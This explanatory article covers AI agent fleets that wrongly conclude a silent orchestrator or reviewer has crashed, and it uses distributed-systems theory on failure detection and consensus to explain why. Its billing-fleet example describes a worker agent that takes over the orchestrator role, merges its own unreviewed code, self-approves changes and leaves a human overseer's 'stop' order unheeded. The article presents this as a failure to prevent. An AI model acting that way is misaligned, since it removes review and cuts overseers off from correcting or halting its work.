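# When AI agents wrongly conclude that a peer or overseer has failed and take over its work

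## Why a silent agent is a problem for the others

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model works toward a goal by taking actions, such as running code, editing files or sending messages, without a person directing each step. An agent fleet is a group of these agents that share out work and run at the same time. They coordinate by message, so each agent can learn about the others only from the messages it receives. When one agent goes silent, the others don't know whether it has failed, but they must either wait for it or take over its work.

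Engineers who build databases and computer networks have faced this choice for decades and developed most of the theory about it. AI agents add a complication because the silent party may be the one whose job is to check the others. An agent that takes over that job by mistake can leave nobody able to correct it.

### Fleets, roles and overseers

Many fleets have an orchestrator, the agent or program that assigns tasks to the others and collects results. The documentation for Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code describes one such arrangement, in which a lead agent fills a shared task list, starts several teammates, has each explore a different side of the problem, and combines their findings.

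A fleet can also let its agents pick their own tasks. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compared this with assigning tasks in advance, using sets of twenty programming subtasks and teams of up to five agents. Teams with assigned tasks had a median speed 1.36 times that of a single agent. For teams that chose their own tasks, the figure was 0.88, partly because their members edited the same files at once and spent whole rounds discussing who should do what. This is a good reason to put one agent in charge of assignments, but all the other agents then depend on it.

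A role, such as orchestrator, is a job that one agent at a time should hold, together with the permissions attached to it. The permissions are easy to overlook, but an agent that takes over as orchestrator gets a to-do list and often also the power to start and stop other agents or publish their work.

An overseer is the person, agent or monitor entitled to approve, correct or stop an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes a codebase where each agent owns a clear task, while people, the overseers in this case, set the goals and review the output.

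In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once, and that the answer came about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages. That averages about 270 messages per agent, or one every twenty minutes if all of them ran the whole time. The estimate is rough because other groups sent some of the messages and many agents probably started late. But in a fleet like that, several minutes without a message from a given agent is probably not unusual.

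A person could not keep track of who is waiting for whom either. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for how agents report their condition, points out that *n* agents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Fifty agents make 1,225 pairs, and 10,000 make about 50 million. In each pair, one agent may be waiting for the other, whose condition it cannot see.

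### Fifteen minutes without a message

A much smaller fleet is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose five parties maintain a company's billing software:

- S is the orchestrator. It assigns tasks, and it alone may merge finished changes into the live program.
- A and B are workers that write the code.
- R is a reviewer, an agent that has to approve each change before S merges it.
- H is a human engineer and the overseer of the whole fleet. H gives instructions to S, which passes them on.

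S normally sends A a message every minute or two but has now sent nothing for 15 minutes. A has finished its task and has no new one. B is halfway through moving customer records to a new format.

At least six different things could be going on.

| Cause | What is happening | What follows if A takes over from S |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | S has stopped for good | A fills an empty role |
| Long computation | S is in the middle of a long model call | S finishes and goes back to assigning tasks |
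| Waiting | S needs a tool, an approval from H, or the end of a rate limit | S resumes when the wait ends |
| Lost or delayed messages | S sent instructions and the network dropped or held them | S is still expecting A's answer |
| Network partition | S is running, but a break in communication separates it from A | S may go on directing B |
| Fault in the listener | S's messages arrive and A's own software fails to read them | Everyone except A still follows S |

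A crash here means that an agent has permanently stopped acting. In a network partition, agents keep running but cannot reach each other. Only the crash leaves S's role empty. In the five other cases S is alive, and in most of them it will eventually continue as orchestrator.

Innocent explanations for an agent's silence are common. A rate limit is a model provider's cap on how many requests a customer may make in a given time, and an agent that hits it must wait until the cap lifts. Gosmar and colleagues' draft has separate labels for this condition, an exhausted budget, a tool that does not respond and a task that awaits human approval. In all of these cases, the agent's program is working properly. One developer surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) described workflows that get stuck waiting for human approval because the orchestration logic never triggers the next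 step. Another described agents that keep calling a service after they have solved the task, until they hit its rate limit.

Ordinary computing also causes delays. Programs can halt for several minutes while the system reclaims unused memory, and messages have taken more than a minute to cross a single data centre, according to lecture notes on distributed systems from the University of Cambridge.

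In each case, A sees only that S's last message came 15 minutes ago. According to the Cambridge notes, this is a problem for computers in general, because a timeout cannot distinguish a crashed machine from a temporarily unresponsive one, or either of them from a lost or delayed message.

A can send S a question, but S may be too busy to answer, and a partition would block the message. A can also ask B. If B heard from S a minute ago, then S is alive and the trouble lies somewhere between S and A. If B has heard nothing either, a crash becomes more likely, but a long computation would silence S toward everybody, and a single partition could have cut off both workers. Gosmar and colleagues describe a further test, in which a status server contacts the silent agent directly at an address set up for the purpose. If the agent answers there but its regular reports are still missing, that suggests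 a fault in the reporting path. If it doesn't answer, most of the possibilities in the table remain.

The underlying problem is asynchrony, which means there is no known upper limit on how long a message or a step of work may take. Suppose S never spends more than ten minutes on a step and sends A a message after each one, and every message arrives within a minute. After 15 minutes of silence, A could then be certain that S had crashed, provided A's own software works. Without those limits, A could not be certain even after an hour. Theorists have shown that no exchange of messages, however clever, can remove this doubt entirely.

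Silence is especially hard to interpret in AI agents because their steps vary so much in how long they take. An approval may have to wait until H returns from lunch. Gosmar and colleagues note that generating images or 3D content can take far longer than producing text, and they recommend setting time limits for each agent and, where useful, for each type of task.

### Waiting for a dead agent, replacing a live one

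Agent A has to either wait for the silent agent S or replace it, and it can make the mistake of waiting when S has crashed or replacing S when it is still alive.

Waiting for a dead agent wastes more and more of the team's time. A sits idle, R goes on approving changes that nobody merges, and B sits idle too once it finishes with the customer records. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured a mild version of this, the extra seconds the average agent waited for the slowest member of its team. The median was 2.64 seconds in teams with fixed assignments and 1.42 seconds in teams whose members could pick up unfinished tasks. Those delays are small, but the agents were only slow. A dead agent holds up its team for as long as the team is willing to wait, and according to the Cambridge notes, waiting forever is no solution.

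Waiting can also be dangerous. Suppose B's work is corrupting the customer records. H notices and orders a stop, but H's orders go through S. While S is dead and nobody has replaced it, the order reaches no one.

Replacing a live agent takes two steps, a false suspicion and then a takeover. A false suspicion is the judgement that an agent has crashed when it has not. A takeover means assuming a role or task in the belief that its holder has failed. A's false suspicion of S does little harm until A acts on it, but the harm can then arrive all at once and be hard to undo.

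A longer wait makes a false suspicion less likely but a real crash more damaging, so designers have to accept some false suspicions and some damage from delay. *MeshHeal* (2026), a system that isolates agents whose work has got worse, faces a similar trade-off. Its designers chose their thresholds by experiment to balance slow detection against the isolation of healthy agents.

In *HearthNet* (2026), which runs smart homes with several agents, each agent sends a heartbeat, a regular message that shows it is still running. If a manager agent misses two in a row (60 seconds by default), the system marks it as unresponsive. By that standard, A would have given up on S long ago. But *HearthNet* reassigns the manager's unfinished tasks only if another live manager has the right capability and the system issues a fresh, time-limited permission for the work. Otherwise the task goes into a queue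 for another attempt, or to a human operator. The draft by Gosmar and colleagues also limits what can be concluded from silence. A status server that stops receiving an agent's reports may label the agent "unreachable", but only a component that can observe the agent's process more directly may label it "crashed".

### What a wrong takeover does

Suppose A takes over and S is alive. The damage can take four forms, and one takeover can cause several of them.

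The mildest consequence is duplicated work. S had already told B to send out this month's invoices. A finds no record that the job is complete and sends them itself, so every customer gets two. The Cambridge notes give the classic example, in which an online shop gets no response to a payment request, repeats it and charges the card twice. The harm depends on whether doing the job twice repeats its effect on the world. If A only recomputes a sales summary, the loss is a little money for computing. Some data-processing systems even repeat work on purpose. Mieczkowski and colleagues cite MapReduce, which gives a slow task to several machines and keeps whichever result comes first.

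Having two agents in one role is worse, because every decision renews the conflict. A paused program normally does not detect that it was paused. The Cambridge notes explain that it resumes where it left off, while the other machines may have already concluded that it crashed. So S comes back and keeps assigning tasks while A is assigning them too, a state engineers call split-brain. S tells B to keep the old customer records, A tells B to delete them, and both appear entitled to give the instruction.

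In an experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues, self-organising teams, in which nobody was clearly in charge of who did what, silently overwrote each other's edits and produced a median of 19 failed tests, against 4 in teams with fixed assignments. The self-organising teams had no orchestrator and none went through a takeover, so this is only indirect evidence about a fleet with two orchestrators. Two orchestrators that do not know about each other seem likely to do no better.

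A could prevent split-brain by switching S off before taking its place, but this could destroy live work. If S was most of the way through a long analysis, that analysis would be lost. The same happens if A deletes S's half-finished files because they look abandoned. *AnovaX* (2026), a voice assistant built from many small agents, has a background process that checks twice a second and marks as killed any agent that has run past its time limit. The rule is based only on elapsed time, so it doesn't distinguish an agent about to finish from one that hung at the start. This is a sensible tradeoff for an assistant that takes screenshots and tells the time, but under the same rule an agent two days into a mathematical proof could lose all its unsaved work.

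A takeover can also remove a check. S never merged a change without R's approval. Suppose that this was only a step in S's instructions, and the merging software doesn't enforce it. A now has permission to merge but not the instruction, and it merges its own code unreviewed. H still sends orders to S, but the workers now take theirs from A, so H can type "stop" and get a confirmation from S while the work continues. All this can happen without anyone planning to shut out the reviewer or the overseer, and without A wanting more power than it needed for the next task.

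The silent party could also have been R, the reviewer. A has finished a change, R has not answered for 15 minutes, and A concludes that R has failed and approves the change itself. This is harder to notice than duplicate invoices, which bring complaints, or contradictory orders, which tend to break something. Skipping the review produces no error message and may even speed up the work.

When a monitoring agent goes silent, the agents it watched are running unmonitored. Gosmar and colleagues recommend a response close to the opposite of a takeover. The coordinator should treat the gap in monitoring as an event that itself needs a response, for example by cutting those agents' permissions until monitoring resumes.

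## Why no agent can be sure that a silent one has failed

In the billing fleet, A has heard nothing from S, the orchestrator, for 15 minutes and cannot tell a crash from a delay. Better software would not solve this. A short proof shows that if delays have no known upper limit, any program that detects every crash will in some circumstances report a live agent as crashed.

### Two runs that look the same

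A run is one complete history of the fleet: what each agent did, when each message arrived, and who crashed.

In the *crash run*, S stops for good at noon. A has to find out eventually, or S's role would stay empty forever. Suppose A's failure detector, which flags agents that may have crashed, flags S at 12:15.

In the *delay run*, S never crashes, but every message it sends from noon onward arrives after 12:15. Every other agent behaves as in the crash run.

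Until 12:15, A receives the same messages at the same times in both runs. Its detector has no other information, so it suspects S at 12:15 in both runs, and in the delay run that suspicion is false.

Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem. If the detector waits until 13:00, there is another run in which S is alive but its messages arrive at 13:01. A could ask S whether it is alive, but the reply could also be late. Randomness doesn't help either. If A's detector is 99% likely to have declared a dead S failed by some hour, it is also 99% likely to have done the same to a live S whose messages all arrive after that hour. A can be certain of never declaring a live agent failed only if it accepts that it may never detect some failures.

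*On the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors in Partially Synchronous Systems* (Larrea, Fernández and Arévalo, 2004) makes this argument under conditions that favor the detector. No message gets lost, and there may even be a limit on message delays, provided that A doesn't know it. The argument still holds because the limit in the delay run can be longer than the time A waits.

They also proved the stronger result that no detector, even one allowed to suspect some living agents, can guarantee that it will always spare at least one survivor for the others to rally around. Imagine four runs, one for each of S, A, B and the reviewer R, in which that agent alone survives and eventually suspects the other three. Now imagine a run in which no agent crashes, but all messages are delayed until the last of those suspicions has occurred. Each agent has the same evidence as in the run where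 it was the sole survivor, so each suspects all the others. This argument assumes that all agents but one might crash. Larrea and colleagues used a longer chain of runs to reach the same conclusion for a fleet in which at most one agent can crash.

### What a failure detector can promise

No failure detector can be perfect, so the question is how good one has to be. The standard vocabulary for answering it comes from Chandra and Toueg's 1996 paper, *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, which classifies detectors by the mistakes they can make. In the paper's model, each agent has its own detector, which keeps a list of agents it suspects have failed. The detector can add a name and later remove it, and two agents' lists may differ at any moment.

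Theorists call an agent "correct" in a run if it never crashes in that run. The word implies nothing about the quality of the agent's work, so "surviving" is less misleading. There are two completeness properties, which concern crashes that a detector must catch:

- **Strong completeness:** eventually, every surviving agent permanently suspects every agent that has crashed.
- **Weak completeness:** eventually, for every agent that has crashed, at least one surviving agent permanently suspects it.

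Four accuracy properties limit false suspicions:

- **Strong accuracy:** nobody suspects an agent before it crashes.
- **Weak accuracy:** there is at least one surviving agent that nobody ever suspects.
- **Eventual strong accuracy:** there is a time after which no surviving agent suspects another surviving agent.
- **Eventual weak accuracy:** there is a time after which at least one surviving agent is free of suspicion by any surviving agent.

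"Eventually" means after some finite time, which no agent needs to know and which can differ from run to run.

A useful detector needs both completeness and accuracy, because it can be strongly complete by permanently suspecting everybody, or strongly accurate by never suspecting anybody. Two completeness properties and four accuracy properties make eight combinations, but Chandra and Toueg showed that only four are effectively different, because agents can turn weak completeness into strong completeness by exchanging lists of suspects. Each agent regularly sends its list to all the others. When A receives B's list, it adds B's suspects to its own and removes B, which must have been alive to send the list. One agent's permanent suspicion of a failed agent therefore spreads to everyone, and the exchange preserves whichever accuracy property the detectors had.

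| Accuracy, combined with strong completeness | Name of the class | Crashes that agreement can survive | Can engineers build it if delays have a limit that nobody knows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Perfect | Any number short of all | No |
| Weak | Strong | Any number short of all | No |
| Eventual strong | Eventually Perfect | Fewer than half | Yes |
| Eventual weak | Eventually Strong | Fewer than half | Yes |

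The "no" entries follow from the run arguments of Larrea and colleagues. The third column depends on what agreement requires.

### Why agreement can take forever

Agents that suspect that S has failed still have to agree on what to do. In the consensus problem, each agent proposes a value, such as "S stays" or "A takes over". Every surviving agent must eventually decide on a value, exactly once. They must all choose the same value, and it must be one that an agent proposed.

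In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no deterministic program can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous system if even one agent might crash. Their result, usually called FLP, is surprising because they made the task so easy. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, although it may take arbitrarily long. The agents only have to choose between 0 and 1, and it is enough for one of them to decide. But they have no synchronised clocks, so they cannot use timeouts, and nothing tells them when another agent has crashed.

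The proof follows the state of the whole system, meaning the memory of every agent plus all messages in transit. Fischer and colleagues call a state *bivalent* if both 0 and 1 are still possible outcomes. They assume that a program solves the problem and construct a run in which the system never leaves the bivalent states.

1. **At least one starting state is bivalent.** Suppose none is. Take a starting state that leads to 0 and another that leads to 1, and turn one into the other by changing one agent's proposal at a time. Somewhere along the way, a single change, say to S's proposal, switches the outcome from 0 to 1. Now suppose that S does nothing at all in either case. The other agents have the same evidence in both, so they decide the same value in both. One of the two states therefore allowed both outcomes after all.

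2. **Any waiting message can arrive without settling the outcome.** Take a bivalent state and a message *m* that is waiting for S. Suppose that the arrival of *m* always settles the outcome, whatever happens before it. Then there must be two states, one step apart, such that *m* settles the outcome as 0 if it arrives in the earlier state and as 1 if it arrives in the later one. If the step between them belongs to another agent, it doesn't interact with S's receipt of *m*, and the two can happen in either order with the same result. The same state would then lead to both 0 and 1, although the outcome is supposed to be settled. So the step belongs to S itself. But S might have crashed just before it, and the others have to be able to decide without S. Let them do so. If S was only slow, it can still take its steps, and depending on whether *m* comes before or after the other step, the system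 ends up committed to 0 or to 1. That contradicts the decision the others have already made.

3. **Repeat forever.** Go round the agents in turn, deliver each one's oldest message, and use step 2 to remain in a bivalent state each time. The agents never decide.

In the resulting endless run, every agent keeps working and every message arrives. The agents still fail to decide because their program has to allow for a crash, even though none happens.

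No deterministic program can always reach agreement if an agent may die partway through. But Fischer and colleagues described a program that does reach agreement if more than half of the agents are alive at the start and none dies along the way, even though the agents don't know in advance which ones are dead. They first work out who has heard from whom, then decide from the proposals of a core group that they can all identify.

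The two-run argument rules out knowing whether S has crashed, whereas FLP rules out guaranteeing a common decision, which might have nothing to do with crashes. The two results are still connected, because Chandra and Toueg showed that any of their eight kinds of failure detector is enough for consensus when a majority of processes survives. Building even the weakest kind in a fully asynchronous system would therefore solve a problem that Fischer and colleagues proved unsolvable there.

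### Agreement with a detector that keeps making mistakes

Chandra and Toueg's program for the Eventually Strong class works even if false suspicions never stop. The agents take turns as coordinator in a fixed order that they all know. With four agents, S, A, B and R, three make a majority, and one round goes like this:

1. Every agent sends the coordinator its current preference, along with the number of the round in which it adopted that preference.
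2. The coordinator waits for three preferences, picks the one with the highest round number and sends it to everybody.
3. Each agent waits for this proposal. If it arrives, the agent adopts it and answers yes. If the agent's detector suspects the coordinator first, the agent answers no.
4. The coordinator waits for three answers. If all three are yes, it announces the decision, and the agents relay the announcement to one another. Otherwise the next agent gets its turn.

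Suppose three of the four agents have adopted "S stays". Any later coordinator has to hear from three agents, at least two of which must have adopted it. Their preference carries the highest round number, so the coordinator has to propose "S stays" again. A false suspicion can therefore waste a round, but it cannot lead to a second, contradictory decision.

The agents decide once a surviving coordinator gets its turn and nobody suspects it for long enough to let it finish. They can keep falsely suspecting R forever, as long as they eventually stop suspecting A. If the detector keeps every agent under suspicion all the time, the agents may never decide, but no two of them will decide differently. In Chandra and Toueg's terms, the program may lose "liveness" (making progress) but keeps "safety" (doing nothing wrong).

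The majority is essential. Suppose the fleet had to tolerate two crashes out of four, so that any two agents must be able to decide without the others. In one run, A and B are dead from the start, and S and R decide that S stays. In another, S and R are dead, and A and B decide that A takes over. In a third, all four are alive, but every message between the two pairs is delayed until both pairs have decided. Each pair has the same evidence as if the other were dead, so S stays and A takes over. Even an Eventually Perfect detector can't prevent this, because its false suspicions only have to stop eventually, which can be after both pairs have decided.

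A detector with weak accuracy would make a majority unnecessary. All the agents would always wait to hear from the one agent that nobody ever suspects, and this would keep their decisions consistent. But nobody can build such a detector without known time limits. Chandra and Toueg also worked out how many false suspicions agreement can tolerate without a guaranteed majority, if detectors withdraw a suspicion once the suspect proves it is alive. The total over the whole run must not exceed the smallest number of agents that might survive. If three of four agents may crash, only one is sure to survive, so the fleet can tolerate only one false suspicion.

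### Omega and leaders that overlap

A detector called Omega is another way to describe the minimum that agreement needs. Instead of a list of suspects, it gives each agent the name of one agent to treat as leader for now. Omega guarantees that after some finite time, all surviving agents permanently get the same name, and that this name belongs to a survivor. Before then, different agents may get different names, including the names of agents that have failed.

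Omega is easy to build from an Eventually Perfect detector. All agents use the same fixed order, say S, A, B, R, and each names as leader the first agent it doesn't suspect. When A falsely suspects S, A names itself while S still names S, so the fleet has two leaders. When S's late messages arrive, A drops the suspicion and names S again. Once false suspicions stop for good, all agents name the same leader. No agent can tell when this has happened, because a long period without false suspicions looks the same whether or not another will follow.

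Chandra, Hadzilacos and Toueg, in *The Weakest Failure Detector for Solving Consensus*, proved that any detector that makes consensus possible must provide at least as much information as the weakest of Chandra and Toueg's classes. Gärtner, Guerraoui and Kouznetsov, in *The CHT Play*, retell the proof in terms of Omega, a detector equivalent to that class for solving consensus when a majority survives.

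Database designers tolerate the overlap. Paxos and Raft, two widely used methods for keeping copies of data consistent, rely on a leader of this kind. *Batman vs Superman Source* (2022), an engineer's essay on choosing leaders, explains that Paxos stays correct with several leaders or none, although it probably won't make progress until there is just one. A Paxos leader can propose a decision, but the decision takes effect only if a majority accepts it. If A and S could each merge code or delete records without asking anyone, having two leaders for even a minute could do lasting harm.

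### Why an election can demand more than agreement

An election is a simple case of consensus if the agents only have to agree on an agent's name. But a role such as orchestrator usually has stricter requirements. Two agents must never hold it at once, and a crashed holder must always be replaced.

In *Election Vs. Consensus in Asynchronous Systems* (1995), Laura Sabel and Keith Marzullo showed that an election of this strict kind is harder than consensus. *Batman vs Superman Source* summarises the core of the argument with two agents. When the leader becomes slow, the other agent suspects it has crashed and has to take over, because the rules don't allow the role to stay empty. But the first agent is still running and acting as leader, so there are two leaders.

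The essay concludes that a strict election needs a Perfect detector. Chandra and Toueg are a little more cautious, listing "a form of leader election" among the problems that a Perfect detector can solve and the weakest of their detectors cannot. For the requirements above, the essay's stronger conclusion seems right, at least for detecting the crash of whoever holds the role. If S never resigns and there are never two holders, A can become orchestrator only after S has crashed. A's promotion would therefore prove that S had crashed, and the two-run argument rules out such proof when time limits are unknown.

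The gap in this reasoning is that S might resign. Under a lease, a permission that lapses unless the holder renews it, S must give up the role when its own clock shows that the lease has expired. But A then has to trust that S's clock runs at roughly the right speed and that S acts on it in time.

Consensus only restricts what the agents decide. Its rules allow them to decide that A is orchestrator while S, which hasn't learned of the decision, is still assigning tasks. A strict election also requires that S has stopped acting as orchestrator by then, which the other agents cannot observe.

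Chandra and Toueg discuss another task that requires knowledge of the crash itself. One agent is supposed to send a message to all the others, and every surviving agent must end up with either the message or a true notice that the sender is faulty. They report that none of the three weaker classes in the table is enough for this task, even if at most one agent can crash. A fleet must solve the same problem if its log is to include entries such as "S crashed before sending the invoices" and every such entry must be true.

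Many programs rely on the "fail-stop" model, which assumes that when an agent crashes, the others reliably find out. Sabel and Marzullo (1994) point out in *Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* that an asynchronous system cannot provide this guarantee.

### Agreeing on who belongs to the fleet

A fleet could instead keep an official list of members and use it to determine which agent is orchestrator. If the list contains S, then S is orchestrator, and if the fleet removes S, the role passes to A, even if S is still running. The fleet no longer has to be right about whether S crashed, as long as every agent goes through the same sequence of lists.

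Under full asynchrony, it is impossible to guarantee even that agents will agree on who is in the group. *On the impossibility of group membership* (1996) proves this for systems with crashes, even if the group may remove or kill live agents that it wrongly suspects. The result covers "primary-partition" membership, in which there is a single official sequence of membership lists. It doesn't cover designs that let separate lists coexist on the two sides of a network break, but for a role that only one agent may hold, two coexisting lists would be split-brain.

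*From Set Membership to Group Membership* (Schiper and Toueg, 2006) separates two jobs involved in keeping a membership list, which are finding out which agents are up and agreeing on each new version of the list. Both are impossible under full asynchrony, but for different reasons. Finding out which agents are up is impossible because a silent agent may have crashed or may only be slow. Agreeing on successive versions of the list is impossible because it is a form of consensus, and this is true even when the list has nothing to do with crashes, such as a list of unsold seats on a flight.

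For a fleet of two agents, the proof again compares runs. The first list is {S, A}. If one agent is dead and the other asks to remove it, the next list must contain only the survivor. If both are alive, but each asks to remove the other and all messages between them are delayed, neither can tell this run from one in which the other is dead. A moves on to {A} and S to {S}, so their second lists differ. For larger fleets, Schiper and Toueg show that a working membership service would solve consensus. Agents that prefer 0 ask to remove one particular member, those that prefer 1 ask to remove another, and the first change to the list determines the agreed value. FLP rules out solving consensus even if only one agent may crash.

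The membership result can be avoided under somewhat milder conditions than the two-run argument. Chandra and Toueg note that unreliable failure detectors are enough to get around it. *On the Possibility of Group Membership Protocols* (Franceschetti and Bruck, 2000) keeps the asynchronous setting and gets around the proof by weakening the requirements on the membership service.

### Do the proofs apply to a real fleet?

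Each proof constructs one bad run and gives no probability for it, so the proofs show that something can go wrong but not that it often does. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their results "do not show that such problems cannot be 'solved' in practice", and saw them as a reason to look for more realistic assumptions about timing and less strict requirements. Whether the conclusions carry over to a fleet of AI agents depends on how well the premises fit such a fleet, and some fit better than others.

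Critics usually attack the premise that message delays have no known limit, since real networks deliver most messages promptly. In 1988, Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer studied a middle ground called partial synchrony. In one of their models, delays have a fixed but unknown limit. In the other, the limit is known but holds only from some unknown moment on, as when a network recovers from a disturbance. Consensus is possible in both models if more than half of the agents keep working.

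Under partial synchrony, agents can also achieve eventual accuracy. Every agent regularly reports that it is alive, and whenever A learns that it has suspected a live agent, it waits longer for that agent the next time. If A's false suspicions of S went on forever, its waiting time would eventually exceed the real limit on delays, and they would stop. So their number is finite, and the detector is Eventually Perfect.

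This is enough for agreement, Omega and membership lists, but A still can't be certain about S now. Larrea and colleagues proved their impossibility results under partial synchrony, and A never knows whether its current suspicion is the last false one. A Perfect detector is possible only with a limit that is known and always holds.

Programming S to abandon any step after ten minutes would not guarantee a limit on its delays, because S can follow that instruction only while it is running. In the documentation for Hazelcast, a system that spreads data over many machines, *Network Partitioning* warns that a very long pause of a program or operating system can split a cluster into parts that operate independently. AI agents have further sources of delay, such as rate limits and approvals from people who are away, so the premise that delays have no known limit probably fits them better than it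 fits most databases.

**The program is deterministic.** FLP depends on this premise, so it does not apply to randomised programs. If agents toss coins when they are stuck, they could in principle still run forever without deciding, but the probability of this is zero. Aguilera and Toueg (1998), in *Failure Detection and Randomization*, combined coin tosses with a failure detector. Their agents are certain to decide if the detector is accurate, and decide with probability 1 otherwise. When no agent crashes or is falsely suspected, they need only two rounds of messages.

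A fleet can reach a common decision by tossing coins, but the tosses contain no information about S. Schiper and Toueg point out that agents can agree on a membership list using randomisation without a failure detector, but that they need some other way to choose whom to propose for removal. If a false suspicion prompts the proposal, A, B and R can agree unanimously in very few rounds to remove an orchestrator that is working normally.

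**All evidence about S comes in messages that may be late.** A can ask B, or any referee that the fleet appoints, but that agent also depends on messages from S. If it has received none, it has no more evidence than A does.

A referee does help with contradictory decisions. Schiper and Toueg describe a server that never fails and keeps the official membership list. It handles requests one at a time and sends out each new version of the list. If S and A each ask for the other's removal, the server handles one request first, and everybody gets the same sequence of lists. The server can also refuse the second request, because it comes from an agent that is no longer a member. This works even in an asynchronous system, but only on the assumption that the server never fails. To avoid that assumption, engineers replace the server with several copies, 2*f* + 1 of them if up to *f* may crash, but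 the copies then have to agree on the order of requests, which again requires solving consensus.

Even a consensus service that works perfectly cannot ensure that a silent agent learns immediately that it has been replaced. *Batman vs Superman Source* describes a leader that pauses for a long time while a consensus service appoints a successor. The service recognizes only one leader, but when the old leader resumes, both machines act as leader.

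Direct observation is better evidence than a referee's silence, but it can confirm only some crashes. If a program on S's machine detects that S's process has ended and reports this to A, then A knows that the process is gone. But the same failure can also take down the whole machine, including the observer, or cut it off from the network. A then gets no report and still can't tell whether S has failed.

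The impossibility results hold even if a crashed agent never comes back and no message gets lost. Real agents can restart, perhaps with half of their memory, and real networks drop messages, which only gives A more possibilities to consider.

**The fleet has to notice every crash.** A fleet can drop this requirement by treating S as crashed only if S's machine confirms it, and otherwise leaving the role empty until H, the human engineer, has checked. A would then never wrongly take over from S without a human decision. However, S's role could stay empty all weekend. That may be the better choice for a role that can merge code or delete records, but checking on one that restarts a stuck download is probably a waste of H's time.

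**The fleet acts on its suspicions.** None of the theorems includes this premise, but a wrong takeover depends on it. In Chandra and Toueg's design, a suspicion is only a hint. An agent that all the others suspect still receives the same messages in the same order, and the others must still accept what it sends, so a false suspicion causes some delay. Chandra and Toueg contrast this with Isis, an older toolkit for building reliable systems, which removed suspects from the group and in effect forced them to crash. A mistaken timeout in Isis removed a working member, and too many could shut down the whole system.

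## How timeouts trade slow detection against false alarms

The theory guarantees only that false suspicions will eventually stop. People who run a fleet need figures for how long a crash can go undetected and how many live agents the detector will wrongly suspect in an hour. In *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000) point out that a detector that takes an hour to suspect a crashed machine can still be used to solve consensus, but is useless to a program that must reach agreement many times a minute.

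### Fixed timeouts

In the simplest detector, S sends A a heartbeat at regular intervals. Each time one arrives, A starts a timer, and if the timer runs out before the next heartbeat, A suspects that S has failed.

Besides the trade-off between slow detection and false suspicions, Chen and colleagues found two avoidable flaws in this design. Suppose S sends a heartbeat at the start of every minute, and A's timeout is 90 seconds.

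- **Whether a late heartbeat causes a false suspicion depends on the one before it.** If the 12:00 heartbeat takes one second to arrive, A's timer runs out at 12:01:31. If the 12:01 heartbeat takes 35 seconds, it comes too late and A suspects S. Had the 12:00 heartbeat taken ten seconds, the timer would have run until 12:01:40, and A would not have suspected anything.
- **Detection can take very long.** Suppose S crashes just after sending a heartbeat, and the network holds that message for ten minutes. A begins to suspect S in the meantime, but drops the suspicion when the message arrives. It then needs another 90 seconds to suspect S for good, 11.5 minutes after the crash.

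Their remedy is to base A's deadlines on when S sends each heartbeat. With a margin of 30 seconds, A must have the 12:00 heartbeat or a later one by 12:00:30, the 12:01 heartbeat or a later one by 12:01:30, and so on. A fast heartbeat no longer shortens the wait for the next one. Detection takes at most the interval plus the margin, which is 90 seconds here. Chen and colleagues proved that no detector with the same heartbeat rate and the same limit on detection time gives the right answer more often.

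This version needs synchronised clocks. *A literature review of failure detection* (Phan-Ba, 2015) describes another version by the same group that works without them. A uses recent heartbeats to estimate when the next one will arrive, then adds a safety margin.

### Measuring a detector's mistakes

Chen and colleagues also proposed three measures for comparing detectors:

- **Detection time** is the time from a crash until A suspects S permanently.
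- **Mistake recurrence time** is the time from the start of one false suspicion to the start of the next.
- **Mistake duration** is the time A takes to correct a false suspicion.

They needed two measures of accuracy, the share of time a detector is right and how often it makes mistakes, because neither determines the other. In one of their examples, a detector alternates between trusting a live machine for 12 units of time and suspecting it for 4. Another trusts it for 3 and suspects it for 1. Both are right 75% of the time, but the second makes four times as many mistakes. A third detector alternates between 8 units of trust and 8 of suspicion. It makes mistakes as often as the first but is right only half the time.

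For takeovers, the number of false suspicions usually matters more than their total length, because a single one is enough for A to take over from S. Length matters if A waits before acting. If most false suspicions end within 30 seconds, A can avoid most wrong takeovers by waiting a minute after it first suspects S, but it will also respond a minute later to every real crash.

### Degrees of suspicion

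The right timeout depends on what A will do when it expires. Pausing new assignments to a worker does little harm and is easy to reverse, so A can do it on weak evidence, but deleting the worker's files should require much stronger evidence. With a single timeout, A has to use the same standard for both.

Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The φ Accrual Failure Detector*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with a number, φ (phi), that rises for as long as the silence lasts. A records the gaps between recent heartbeats and calculates their mean and variance. It assumes that the gaps follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and computes

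φ = −log₁₀ *P*(*t*),

where *t* is the time since the last heartbeat and *P*(*t*) is the probability that a gap between heartbeats is longer than *t*. So φ is 1 when only 10% of gaps last that long, 2 at 1% and 3 at 0.1%.

Suppose the gaps between S's heartbeats average 60 seconds with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. Then φ reaches 1 after 73 seconds of silence, 2 after 83 seconds and 3 after 91 seconds. If the standard deviation is 30 seconds instead, φ takes 153 seconds to reach 3, so the detector waits longer for an agent whose heartbeats are irregular.

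Hayashibara and colleagues describe how a program that hands out jobs could use this number. When the number reaches a low threshold, the program stops sending new jobs to the silent worker. At a moderate threshold, it cancels the worker's unfinished jobs and gives them to others. At a high threshold, it removes the worker from its list and frees the worker's resources.

A φ of 3 means that a live S would stay silent this long after only one heartbeat in a thousand. It does not mean that S has crashed with 99.9% probability, because that probability also depends on how common crashes are. Suppose S crashes once in every 10,000 heartbeats, or about once a week at one heartbeat per minute. Over those 10,000 heartbeats, a threshold of 3 produces about ten false suspicions and one true one, so about ten in eleven suspicions are wrong.

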